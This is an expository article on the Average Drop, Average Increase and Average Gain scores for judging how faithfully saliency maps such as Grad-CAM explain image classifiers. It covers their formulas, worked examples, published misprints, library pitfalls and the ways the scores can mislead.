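# Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain: scoring the faithfulness of saliency maps, and where the scores fail

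## Saliency maps and the question a faithfulness test asks

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, without explaining why. A saliency map tries to explain the output partly, using a grid of values from 0 to 1 over the image that is meant to show how much each part contributed. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these maps, and different methods often produce conflicting maps. Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain are three scores for telling better maps from worse ones. All three are computed by multiplying the image by the map, which darkens the parts with low values, then running the classifier again and comparing its confidence with that on the original image. Average Drop measures the confidence lost, Average Increase counts the images on which confidence rises, and Average Gain measures the size of the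 rises. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed the first two in *Grad-CAM++*, along with a new method for computing saliency maps.

### Logits, probabilities and feature maps

Most work on these scores concerns convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in late layers respond to something more like object parts. The grids also get smaller deeper in the network. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically produces grids of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, though there may be a thousand of them.

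From these last feature maps the network computes one number per class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class *c*. The sum in the denominator ties each class to its rivals. Say a network has three classes, dog, cat and fox, and gives a photograph the logits 5, 3 and 1. The dog's probability is then about 0.87. If some change to the picture pulls the cat's logit down to 1 and leaves the dog's where it was, the dog's probability climbs to 0.96, although the network has found no further evidence of a dog. Average Drop and its companions are normally computed from probabilities, while the best-known way of drawing the maps works from logits, so the two can come apart.

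### The class activation map

A class activation map (CAM) is a saliency map built as a weighted sum of one layer's feature maps. The idea comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, who worked with networks of a particular shape. After the last convolutional layer, such a network adds up each feature map over all its cells and computes every logit as a weighted sum of those totals. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects that feature map to class *c*. Then

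$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Only the order of summation has changed, but the right-hand side has a cell-by-cell reading. The inner sum is what one cell contributes to the logit, and the grid of those contributions is the map. Apart from a bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the cells add up to the logit exactly. (That goes for cells, not pixels: a value in the last layer can depend on a patch of the photograph much larger than the square directly beneath it.)

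Few networks have this shape. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the fully connected layers out of existing networks and train them further, in most cases at a cost of one or two points of accuracy. Later methods keep the weighted sum and find the weights in other ways, so that the network can stay as it is. Their general form is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, added that step on the ground that cells with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. A map of this kind therefore shows evidence for a class and never evidence against it. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they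 read and how they evaluate the result.

Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each cell of a feature map, which is how fast the logit would rise if the cell's value increased slightly. It then averages these gradients over the cells to get the feature map's weight. The method needs no retraining, and on networks with the architecture that Zhou and colleagues used, it reproduces their original map.

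Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected that a plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover a larger area. In their toy example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to the object over 15, 4 and 2 cells, so Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller regions appear faint in the saliency map. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted average of the positive gradients, which highlights all three regions equally in this example.

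In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues weight feature maps without using gradients. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, use it as a mask, and weight it by how much the masked image raises the class score over a black image. As part of their case, they give an example in which the feature map for a head had the largest Grad-CAM weight of the three they compared, 0.035, but raised the class score least when the network received only the region it highlighted. The example shows that two reasonable definitions of a feature map's importance can rank the maps differently, though one chosen example proves little about gradients in general.

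### From a coarse grid to a masked image

The formula yields 49 or 196 numbers with no fixed scale, which must be processed before they can be applied to a photograph. The usual first step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with distance-weighted averages of the neighbouring cells. This interpolation produces the smooth contours in published heatmaps, but it adds no detail. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to separate one whisker from the next. Zhou and colleagues attributed the poor localisation of GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier, to its 7 by 7 grid. Their modified version, with a 14 by 14 grid, reduced the localisation error from 49.3 to 43.0 percent.

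Next comes scaling to the range from 0 to 1, commonly by the min-max rule:

$$M = \frac{L - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

This rescaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, however strong or weak the original evidence was. The last step multiplies the image by *M*, pixel by pixel. A pixel of brightness 200 stays at 200 where the map is 1, falls to 100 where the map is 0.5, and turns black where the map is 0.

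The product is the masked image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it the explanation map, as do Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. But Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use that phrase for the map that does the masking. Let *p* be the probability the classifier gives the class on the full image, and *o* the probability it gives the same class on the masked image. The three scores use only these two numbers for each image.

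### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who evaluate explanations often fail to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized in language model research in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. For a saliency map to be faithful, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires it to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat this as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

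Domeniconi and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between a faithful map and one that matches a user's expectations. A classifier has to detect tumours in X-rays, and every training image with a tumour also happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to detect the cross. A map that highlights the cross is faithful, but a user who expects to see a tumour will call it a bad map. The user would prefer a map that highlights the tumour, even though it would misrepresent what the network relies on.

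The cross is invented, but real X-rays contain similar marks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system an image came from. It got 22,050 of 22,062 images right for one system and 8,386 of 8,388 for another. Their activation maps showed laterality labels, the small markers that distinguish left from right, among the influential features. The hospital helps predict pneumonia, because 34.2 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia and only 1.2 percent of those from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 (the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one). A pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from a third.

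In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on whole chest X-rays. The networks did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images that showed only the lungs. This need not all be due to shortcuts, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, two of the five conditions tested, can show outside the lung outline. Still, a saliency map that highlighted only the lungs would deserve some suspicion with these networks.

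A saliency map can help expose such a habit. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, but it was only 82 percent accurate on their test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers rebalanced the training set and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 90 percent. The retraining is the persuasive part, because a map that highlights hairstyles is evidence of a shortcut only if the map is faithful, and the higher accuracy gave some support from outside the map.

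Asking people which map they prefer measures plausibility. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran such a study and sensibly reported it apart from their faithfulness scores. Thirteen people with no background in the field compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the remaining 84.23 went to "same". The participants had to choose the map that best described the object in the image, so their choices tell us little about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using any such judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

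### Testing a map without an answer key

Human annotations run into the same difficulty. Many datasets come with boxes or outlines around the objects, and it is easy to measure how well a map overlaps with them, but they only record where the object is. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that a network may detect cows by the grass or a car by the road, and that a map which correctly marks the road scores lower against the car's box. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argues that in medical images, better overlap with an annotated lesion supports a claim about localisation but does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on clinically relevant evidence.

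Real images have no ground-truth saliency map, and more careful annotation would not produce one, because the right map depends on the network as well as the picture. Two networks can give a photograph the same label using different parts of it, and the map is supposed to reveal which parts each network used.

Artificial images can come closer to providing an answer key. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution, so the background could not indicate the class. Their networks reached about 99 percent accuracy on test images, which they could hardly have done without using the shapes, so the shape's pixels can serve as the answer key. This key may still include pixels the network doesn't use, because a network might recognise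 a triangle from one corner and ignore the rest. In photographs, the background can also help identify the class. If a species of bird nearly always appears in front of trees, the outline of the bird may leave out much of what the classifier uses.

With ordinary photographs, researchers test a map by changing the input. If the map marks the parts that matter to the prediction, keeping those parts should preserve the prediction and removing them should damage it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this reasoning to an assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The assumption fails when a network needs two things together, such as a wheel and a windscreen, and responds only weakly to either alone.

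Some tests change the image gradually. Deletion, one of two scores from Petsiuk and colleagues, removes pixels in order from most to least salient and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so a low value is good. Insertion, the other score, adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred canvas, so a high value is good. Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain instead use a single masked image, in which each pixel keeps the share of its brightness that the map assigns to it.

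Either way, the classifier has to classify pictures unlike those in its training data, a weakness that *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) concedes for perturbation tests in general. When confidence falls on a half-darkened photograph, part of the fall may come from lost evidence and part from the picture's odd look, and *o* alone does not separate the two.

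## Computing the three scores

Computing the scores takes two runs of the classifier per image, one for *p* and one for *o*. The steps are as follows.

1. Choose a trained classifier and a set of images. Many evaluations use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 images at random from its validation set.
2. Run the classifier on the full image, with softmax as the last step. Note the class with the highest probability. That probability is *p*.
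3. Compute the saliency map for that class, fit it to the image, and multiply the two.
4. Run the classifier on the masked image and read off the probability of the same class, even if another class now ranks first. This is *o*.
5. Turn each pair into a value with one of the formulas below, and average over the images.

In step 2, Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose the class that the network predicts. *JAFAR* (2025), which introduces a way of enlarging feature maps, does the same but keeps only images that the network classified correctly. Using every image's true label instead would include images where the network gave that label almost no probability. Because Average Drop is relative, a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 would then count as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With a thousand classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.001, and usually far more.

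### Average Drop

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i-o_i)}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of images. Papers usually write *Y* for *p* and *O* for *o*. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reason that a good map highlights the regions most relevant to the decision. They expect confidence to fall with any map, possibly because the masking removes context. They consider the map with the smaller drop better because it has kept more of what the network needed, "be it the object or the context".

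Dividing by *p* makes the fall relative to the original confidence. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50 percent. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) shows a photograph on which confidence goes from 0.8756 to 0.7442, a drop of 15 percent. Taking the maximum with zero counts any rise in confidence as a drop of zero, so a rise on one image can't cancel a fall on another.

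### Average Increase and Win %

$$\mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,o_i>p_i\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if confidence rose and 0 otherwise, so an exact tie does not count. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed this score as a complement to AD because they expected that on some images the map would remove distracting context and make the network more confident. They called it "% Increase in Confidence", a name still used alongside "Average Increase". Wang and colleagues use the similar name "Increase of Confidence" for a different quantity, which sets the weights in Score-CAM.

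The Grad-CAM++ paper also used a third score, Win %, which is the percentage of images on which confidence falls less with one method's map than with another's. *SS-CAM* (2020) introduced two smoothed variants of Score-CAM and reported Win % scores of 49.8 and 47.8 for them against Score-CAM, so each won on fewer than half the images.

Win % compares a method with a named rival, and the results of these comparisons do not always form a ranking. Suppose that on the same three images method A loses 10, 20 and 30 percent of the confidence, B loses 20, 30 and 10, and C loses 30, 10 and 20. All three have an AD of 20, but A beats B on two of the three images, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

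### The Grad-CAM++ experiment

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ maps with Grad-CAM maps on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. They used an off-the-shelf model for ImageNet and fine-tuned the network for Pascal VOC 2007, a smaller dataset with 2,510 validation images, on that dataset's training images. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on AlexNet, an older network, and ResNet-50, a newer one. Each cell below gives the Grad-CAM++ figure first and the Grad-CAM figure second.

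| Network and dataset | AD (lower is better) | AI (higher is better) | Win % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 / 29.28 |
| VGG-16, Pascal VOC | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 / 39.44 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 / 39.49 |
| ResNet-50, Pascal VOC | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 / 41.39 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 / 13.44 |
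| AlexNet, Pascal VOC | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 / 27.21 |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower AD in every row, but on Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM has the higher AI with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With VGG-16, the difference is 62 images out of 2,510. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless write that the VGG-16 results on this dataset once again support the superior performance of Grad-CAM++, and they don't discuss the AI result.

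A side experiment in the Grad-CAM++ paper gives further reason to doubt AI. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, and to test that choice, the paper repeats the Pascal VOC comparison on VGG-16 with negative gradients included. AD rose to 32.43, worse than Grad-CAM's, and the altered method won on only 26.09 percent of the images. The paper presents these results as proof that positive gradients are critical. But the altered method's AI was 19.12, slightly above the full method's 18.96, so AI alone would rank the altered method higher.

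Win % can also mislead, because it counts narrow and wide wins equally. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ wins on 60.51 percent of the images, although the two methods are only 1.46 points apart in AD. The two Win % figures for VGG-16 on Pascal VOC add up to 100.91, which is impossible if each image has one winner. They add up to exactly 100 in every other row, so a typo seems more likely than a different way of counting ties.

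Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested one other explanation for their AD results, that Grad-CAM++ simply leaves more of the picture visible. They cut the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps at the same quantiles, so that both kept the same share of pixels, and plotted *o* as a percentage of *p*. Confidence with Grad-CAM++ was at least as high as with Grad-CAM at every cut. This is better evidence for Grad-CAM++ than the AD figures alone.

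They also noticed that more accurate networks have lower AD. On ImageNet, it is lowest for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three, and highest for AlexNet, the least accurate. They suggest that the score might help to find networks that generalise better. But because AD depends on both the map and the network, scores from different networks can't be used to rank saliency methods. For example, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, at 30.36, looks twice as good as Grad-CAM++ on AlexNet, at 62.75, although Grad-CAM++ has the lower AD on both networks.

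### Average Gain

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, added the third score alongside a method that adjusts each map to keep the network's confidence high:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;o_i-p_i)}{1-p_i}$$

Their reason was Fake-CAM, a map equal to 1 everywhere except in one corner. It explains nothing, but it scores well on both AD and AI because the masked image is nearly identical to the original. Confidence hardly falls, and on close to half the images it rises slightly. AG measures the size of these rises, which are tiny. On ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found that Fake-CAM had an AI of 46.0, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 44.4, but an AG of only 1.6 against 17.6. In their abstract, they say they fix "a fundamental flaw" in two of the most common metrics, but they kept both and reported AG alongside them.

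*JAFAR* calls the denominator, 1 − *p*, the room for improvement. A network whose confidence starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, while one that starts at 0.50 can gain up to 0.50. Dividing the gain by 1 − *p* gives the share of the possible gain that the masked image achieved.

### Four images worked through

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities on four images.

| Image | *p* | *o* | Drop, as a share of *p* | Did confidence rise? | Gain, as a share of 1 − *p* |
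|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | yes | 0.25 / 0.50 = 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | yes | 0.01 / 0.10 = 10% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% | no | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **AD = 25** | **AI = 50** | **AG = 15** |

Each score is its column's total divided by four, so the zeros count toward the average. Averaging the drop over only the two images where confidence fell would give 50 instead of 25. Each drop also has to be divided by its image's *p* before averaging. Dividing the sum of the drops (0.35) by the sum of the *p* values (2.40) gives 14.6 instead. Leaving out the maximum with zero gives 12.2, because the rises on images 2 and 3 then offset part of the falls.

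Image 3 may look odd. Its confidence rose by only 0.01, but it contributes a gain of 10 percent. The reason becomes clear if one follows the probability that the image does *not* belong to the class, which is 1 − *p* before masking and 1 − *o* after. On image 3 this fell from 0.10 to 0.09, a relative drop of 10 percent. The same holds in general. Putting 1 − *p* in place of *p* and 1 − *o* in place of *o* in the AD formula gives

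$$\frac{\max\big(0,\;(1-p)-(1-o)\big)}{1-p}=\frac{\max(0,\;o-p)}{1-p}$$

which is the AG formula. Average Gain is therefore Average Drop computed for "not this class". If a classifier knows only dogs and cats, the AG of a set of maps for "dog" is exactly the AD for "cat" on the same masked images.

The symmetry is useful when checking results, since no image can have both a drop and a gain. With probabilities, both values lie between 0 and 100 percent, and the gain reaches 100 only if the masked image makes the network completely certain. AD divides by zero at *p* = 0, and AG does so at *p* = 1. The second case occurs in practice because single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability within a few hundred-millionths of 1 to exactly 1. Such images have no room to gain, so the natural rule is to count their gain as zero.

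### Formulas that go wrong when copied

The four pairs are also a quick way to check a published formula, and several formulas give the wrong result on them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues print AD as a sum multiplied by 100, without dividing by the number of images, *N*, although their text describes an average over the dataset. Wang and colleagues print the same expression, which gives 100 on the four pairs instead of 25. On the 2,000 images in their experiment, it would turn the 31.5 they report for Score-CAM into 63,000, so they evidently divided by *N* in practice. They also leave the factor of 100 out of AI, which would turn their 30.6 percent into 0.306. Poppi and colleagues define AD for a single image, so their formula doesn't need to divide by *N*.

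A wrong denominator is harder to notice than errors of that size, because the result can look reasonable. Domeniconi and colleagues print AD with *o* in the denominator instead of *p*. Image 1 then has a drop of 33 percent and image 4 a drop of 300 percent, and the average is 83.3 percent. This version has no upper limit, so a few images on which the network loses nearly all its confidence can dominate the mean. It is probably a misprint, because the same paper puts 1 − AD into ADCC, a combined score that makes sense only if AD stays between 0 and 1. A reader who codes the formula as printed will get the wrong numbers, and possibly a different ranking of methods.

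A similar error appears in the AG formula given by Sicre (2023), one of the people who introduced the score. The slides for the talk *Visual interpretability* divide the gain by *p* instead of 1 − *p* and omit the division by *N*. With the averaging restored, the slide's formula gives 12.8 instead of 15 for the four pairs, a difference that is easy to miss. On other data the difference can be much larger: if confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the correct gain is 58 percent, but the slide's formula gives 1,100 percent. Torres Figueroa, who also helped introduce AG, and *JAFAR* both use 1 − *p*, and only that denominator measures the room for improvement.

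*SS-CAM* describes AD as the "maximum positive difference" between the two predictions, which a reader could mistake for the largest drop in the dataset. The formula takes the maximum of the drop and zero for each image separately.

### Logits in place of probabilities

In all the formulas, *p* and *o* must be probabilities, but many networks return logits, and the user has to apply the softmax. With logits, the 1 − *p* in AG has no meaning. Suppose the class has a logit of 5 on the full image and 6 on the masked one. The formula gives (6 − 5) / (1 − 5), a gain of minus 25 percent, even though the evidence for the class went up.

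AD on logits fails less visibly. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the score, even though the probabilities stay the same. For example, a fall from 5 to 4 is a drop of 20 percent, but if 100 is added to every logit, the same fall is from 105 to 104, a drop of less than 1 percent.

AI is still a valid count when computed from logits, but it counts something different. In the earlier example of the dog, the cat and the fox, the dog's probability rose while its logit stayed the same, so the image counts as an increase with probabilities but not with logits.

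### Two software libraries

Xplique (for Keras and TensorFlow) and TorchCAM (for PyTorch) both implement these scores, and both are easy to run on logits by accident. Neither library applies softmax unless the user sets it, through `activation` in Xplique or `logits_fn` in TorchCAM, so a model that returns logits is scored on logits by default. Xplique's guide to *Average Gain* warns about this and recommends `activation="softmax"` for such models. TorchCAM's example passes in a softmax function but does not explain why.

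The Xplique guide also gives the range of AG for one image as 0 to "potentially > 1". When the scores are true probabilities, AG cannot exceed 1, because *o* never exceeds 1. A value above 1 probably means that the softmax is missing.

The opposite mistake is to add a softmax to a model that already has one. The second softmax takes in probabilities, which differ by at most 1, so it pushes the output towards a uniform distribution. With a thousand classes, no image can then have a drop of more than about 63 percent or a gain of more than about 0.2 percent. An AG near zero for every method is a reason to check whether the model already ends in a softmax.

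TorchCAM computes AD and AI but not AG. It takes a CAM extractor, the object that produces the maps, and applies it to the images. This makes it easy to compare the library's own methods, but a map from another source, or a constant map used as a control, needs a wrapper that behaves like an extractor. Xplique takes finished maps as an array, so the maps can come from any source.

Xplique's *Average Increase in Confidence* can return a 0 or 1 for each image, and its AG function can also return a value for each. These values are worth saving because they show whether a few images largely determine the average, and they let the user compare two methods image by image, as Win % does, without running the classifier again. Both libraries report fractions instead of percentages, so an AD of 25 appears as 0.25.

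## What each score responds to and what it ignores

The scores use only *p* and *o*, so we can work out much of their behaviour from the formulas, without a network or a published experiment.

### Size, sign and starting confidence

AD ignores rises in confidence, so a map that leaves a network's confidence at 0.50 scores the same as one that raises it to 0.99. AD measures each drop relative to the original confidence, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 scores the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first removes 45 times as much probability.

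Average Increase (AI) depends only on the direction of the change in confidence. A rise of 0.0001 and a rise of 0.5 each add one image to the count. Poppi and colleagues call it "too discrete" for measuring how much confidence rises. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) note in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* that a score of 0 or 1 per image is useful only as an average over many images.

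AG measures a rise as a fraction of the room left above *p*. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 counts as 50 percent, the same as a rise from 0.02 to 0.51. Education researchers use the same fraction, (*y* − *x*) / (1 − *x*), to measure a student's progress from a mark of *x* on one test to *y* on the next. *Individual gain and engagement with mathematical understanding* (2014) gives its range as minus infinity to 1. AG replaces negative values with zero because otherwise a single image whose confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.50 would contribute −4,900 percent and cancel perfect gains on 49 others.

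The same paper values the fraction partly because it has a low correlation with the first score. There is no reason to expect a low correlation for a classifier. The table shows how far the logit of the class of interest must move to produce a drop or a gain of 50 percent, assuming masking leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Starting confidence *p* | Fall in logit for a 50% drop | Rise in logit for a 50% gain |
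|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 3.93 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

AD is most sensitive on images where the network was unsure and barely responds where it was confident. If a map takes confidence from 0.999 to 0.98, the class loses about 3 points of logit, but the drop is only 1.9 percent. AG is most sensitive where the network was confident. Its treatment of a rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 looks less strange in logits, because the change is about as large as in a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Neither scale is the correct one. The same method can get quite different scores on two test sets just because the network is more confident on one of them, so it helps to publish the distribution of *p* with the scores.

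AD is also poor at separating bad maps from worse ones, because no drop can exceed 100 percent. A fall from 0.9 to 0.01 gives 98.9 percent, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.0001 gives 99.99 percent. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied their scores to 3,000 sports videos, Grad-CAM came close to this limit with an AD of 95.26, while Grad-CAM++ had an AD of 59.79.

One signed number can combine the two scalings. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) uses such a number to compare the results of two methods, dividing an improvement by the gap between the reference value and the maximum, and a deterioration by the reference value. With *p* as the reference, each image would contribute either its gain or minus its drop, and the average would equal AG − AD. For the four images in the earlier example, that is 15 − 25 = −10. The drawback is that a gain on one image again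 offsets a drop on another.

### A map that hides nothing

If a map equals 1 everywhere, the masked image is the original image, so *o* equals *p*. AD is then 0, its best possible value, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out. AI and AG are also 0, which is their worst possible value.

Suppose the map darkens a few pixels slightly, changing the confidence on each of the four earlier images by 0.001.

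| Image | *p* | *o* | Drop | Did confidence rise? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.799 | 0.125% | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0 | yes | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.901 | 0 | yes | 1% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.5% | no | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **AD = 0.16** | **AI = 50** | **AG = 0.3** |

AD is still almost perfect and AG is still close to its worst, but AI rises from 0 to 50. AI was also 50 in the original example, where the changes in confidence were up to 250 times as large.

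The jump does not depend on the choice of 0.001. When the disturbance is small enough, halving it roughly halves the change in confidence on each image but doesn't reverse its direction. AD and AG therefore shrink towards 0 along with the disturbance, while AI stays the same because it depends on how many images rise in confidence. Slightly darkening an area unrelated to the class is about as likely to raise confidence as to lower it, so AI should be near 50, and the published values for Fake-CAM are a little below that.

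A high AI can therefore mean that a map removes distracting context, or that it removes almost nothing. Dividing AG by AI helps to distinguish these cases, because it gives the average gain on the images where confidence rose. In the ResNet-50 results of Zhang and colleagues, that average is about 40 percent for Grad-CAM and 3.5 percent for Fake-CAM.

AG handles the nearly all-ones map well, but it doesn't reward a map for keeping confidence unchanged. Xplique's guide interprets a high AG as a sign that the marked features are enough to "maintain or increase" confidence, yet a map that exactly maintains it on every image gets an AG of 0. A faithful map need not raise confidence. If a photograph shows a dog on a bare floor and the network relies only on the dog, the right map keeps the dog, and there may be no distracting context to remove. Nobody knows what AI or AG a perfectly faithful set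 of maps would get on ImageNet. Above some unknown value, a higher score may no longer mean a more faithful set of maps.

### Different maps with the same score

For a given network, set of images and choice of classes, every *p* is fixed, and the map affects the scores only through *o*. If two maps lead to the same *o* on every image, they get the same AD, AI and AG, however different they look. The same is true of any other score computed from *p* and *o* alone. AD, AI and AG summarise the same pairs of numbers in three ways, although *JAFAR*, which reports them among other scores, describes each of its metrics as capturing a distinct aspect of a map's quality.

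For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the test reduces the enlarged map's 50,176 values to one number, *o*. It is easy to construct maps that differ in important ways but have the same *o*.

If nothing in a strip along the bottom of the image affects a network's output, setting any saliency map's values there to 1 falsely marks the strip as highly important. The masked image changes only inside the strip, so the network returns the same probabilities, *o* doesn't change, and all three scores stay the same. Real methods make this mistake. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tested CAM methods on a network whose output doesn't depend on the bottom of the image and found that all except HiResCAM highlighted that part to some extent.

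Black pixels create a similar problem, even when the network uses them. Multiplying a brightness of 0 by any value gives 0, so the map's values there don't affect the masked image. On a chest X-ray, where the background and much of the lungs are dark, a map could mark the darkest areas as essential or irrelevant and *o* would hardly change.

A map can also leave out something important without scoring worse. Suppose a photo shows two dogs, and the network responds to both but would be just as confident with either one alone. Maps that mark only the left dog, only the right dog, or both can all have the same *o*. So two maps with equal scores may differ both in what they wrongly include and in what they leave out.

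AG has the same limit, although Zhang and colleagues introduced it to fix AD and AI. *SVD-Fusion CAM* cites their criticism of AD and AI as its reason for omitting both scores, but it measures faithfulness with insertion and deletion rather than AG.

### Larger maps usually lose less

None of the three formulas contains a term for the area that a map marks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues generally expect a smaller drop from a map with a larger area, so they also compared Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM at equal areas. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that when a map includes irrelevant regions by mistake, the masked image shows more of the original, so the class probability is unlikely to fall. The probability of "dog" may still fall if the extra region contains a cat, but a method that marks larger areas will usually have an advantage in AD.

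A test on VGG-16 by Zhang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret *o* when areas differ. They used the annotated box around the object as a saliency map, then did the same with everything outside the box. The background map, which hides the object, scored better on all three metrics, with an AD of 44.0 against 67.2 for the box, an AI of 16.3 against 9.2, and an AG of 2.8 against 2.3.

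They take this as evidence that networks use the context as well as the object, and that finding the object and explaining the prediction are different tasks. That may be right, but the background can also cover a larger area than the box, and the two masks leave black regions of different shapes. The scores cannot separate the effect of the network's use of context from the effects of these other differences.

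Domeniconi and colleagues tested several metrics, including AD, on their artificial images. They applied ten saliency methods to four networks, measured how similar each map was to the true outline of the shape, and calculated how closely each metric's scores followed that similarity. AD had the weakest correlation of the metrics tested. It also came last on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time to see which affect the prediction.

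A low correlation is expected from a score that does not penalise extra area. Some of the shapes are very small, so a map that spreads even slightly beyond the outline quickly loses similarity, while its AD may not get worse at all. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's code may use the same wrong denominator as its printed formula for AD, which could explain part of the poor result.

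### When Average Drop and Average Increase disagree

In most published comparisons, the same method scores better on both AD and AI. Poppi and colleagues tested four methods on each of six networks, plus a fifth on VGG-16, using all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Leaving out Fake-CAM, their results give 40 comparisons between two methods on the same network. In 39 of them, the method with the lower AD also has the higher AI. The exception is on ResNeXt-101, where Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant that smooths the gradients, has a slightly lower AD than Grad-CAM++ (9.49 against 9.74) but also a lower AI (40.43 against 42.63).

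Gomez and colleagues compared nine ways of producing saliency maps for microscope images of embryos. AD and AI rank the five worst methods in the same order but disagree about the best four. Score-CAM has the lowest AD, at 10.8. Ablation-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the class score falls without it, has an AD of 11.1 and the highest AI, at 57 against 52 for Score-CAM. These figures come from a random sample of 100 images, so the difference in AI is only five images, which chance could explain.

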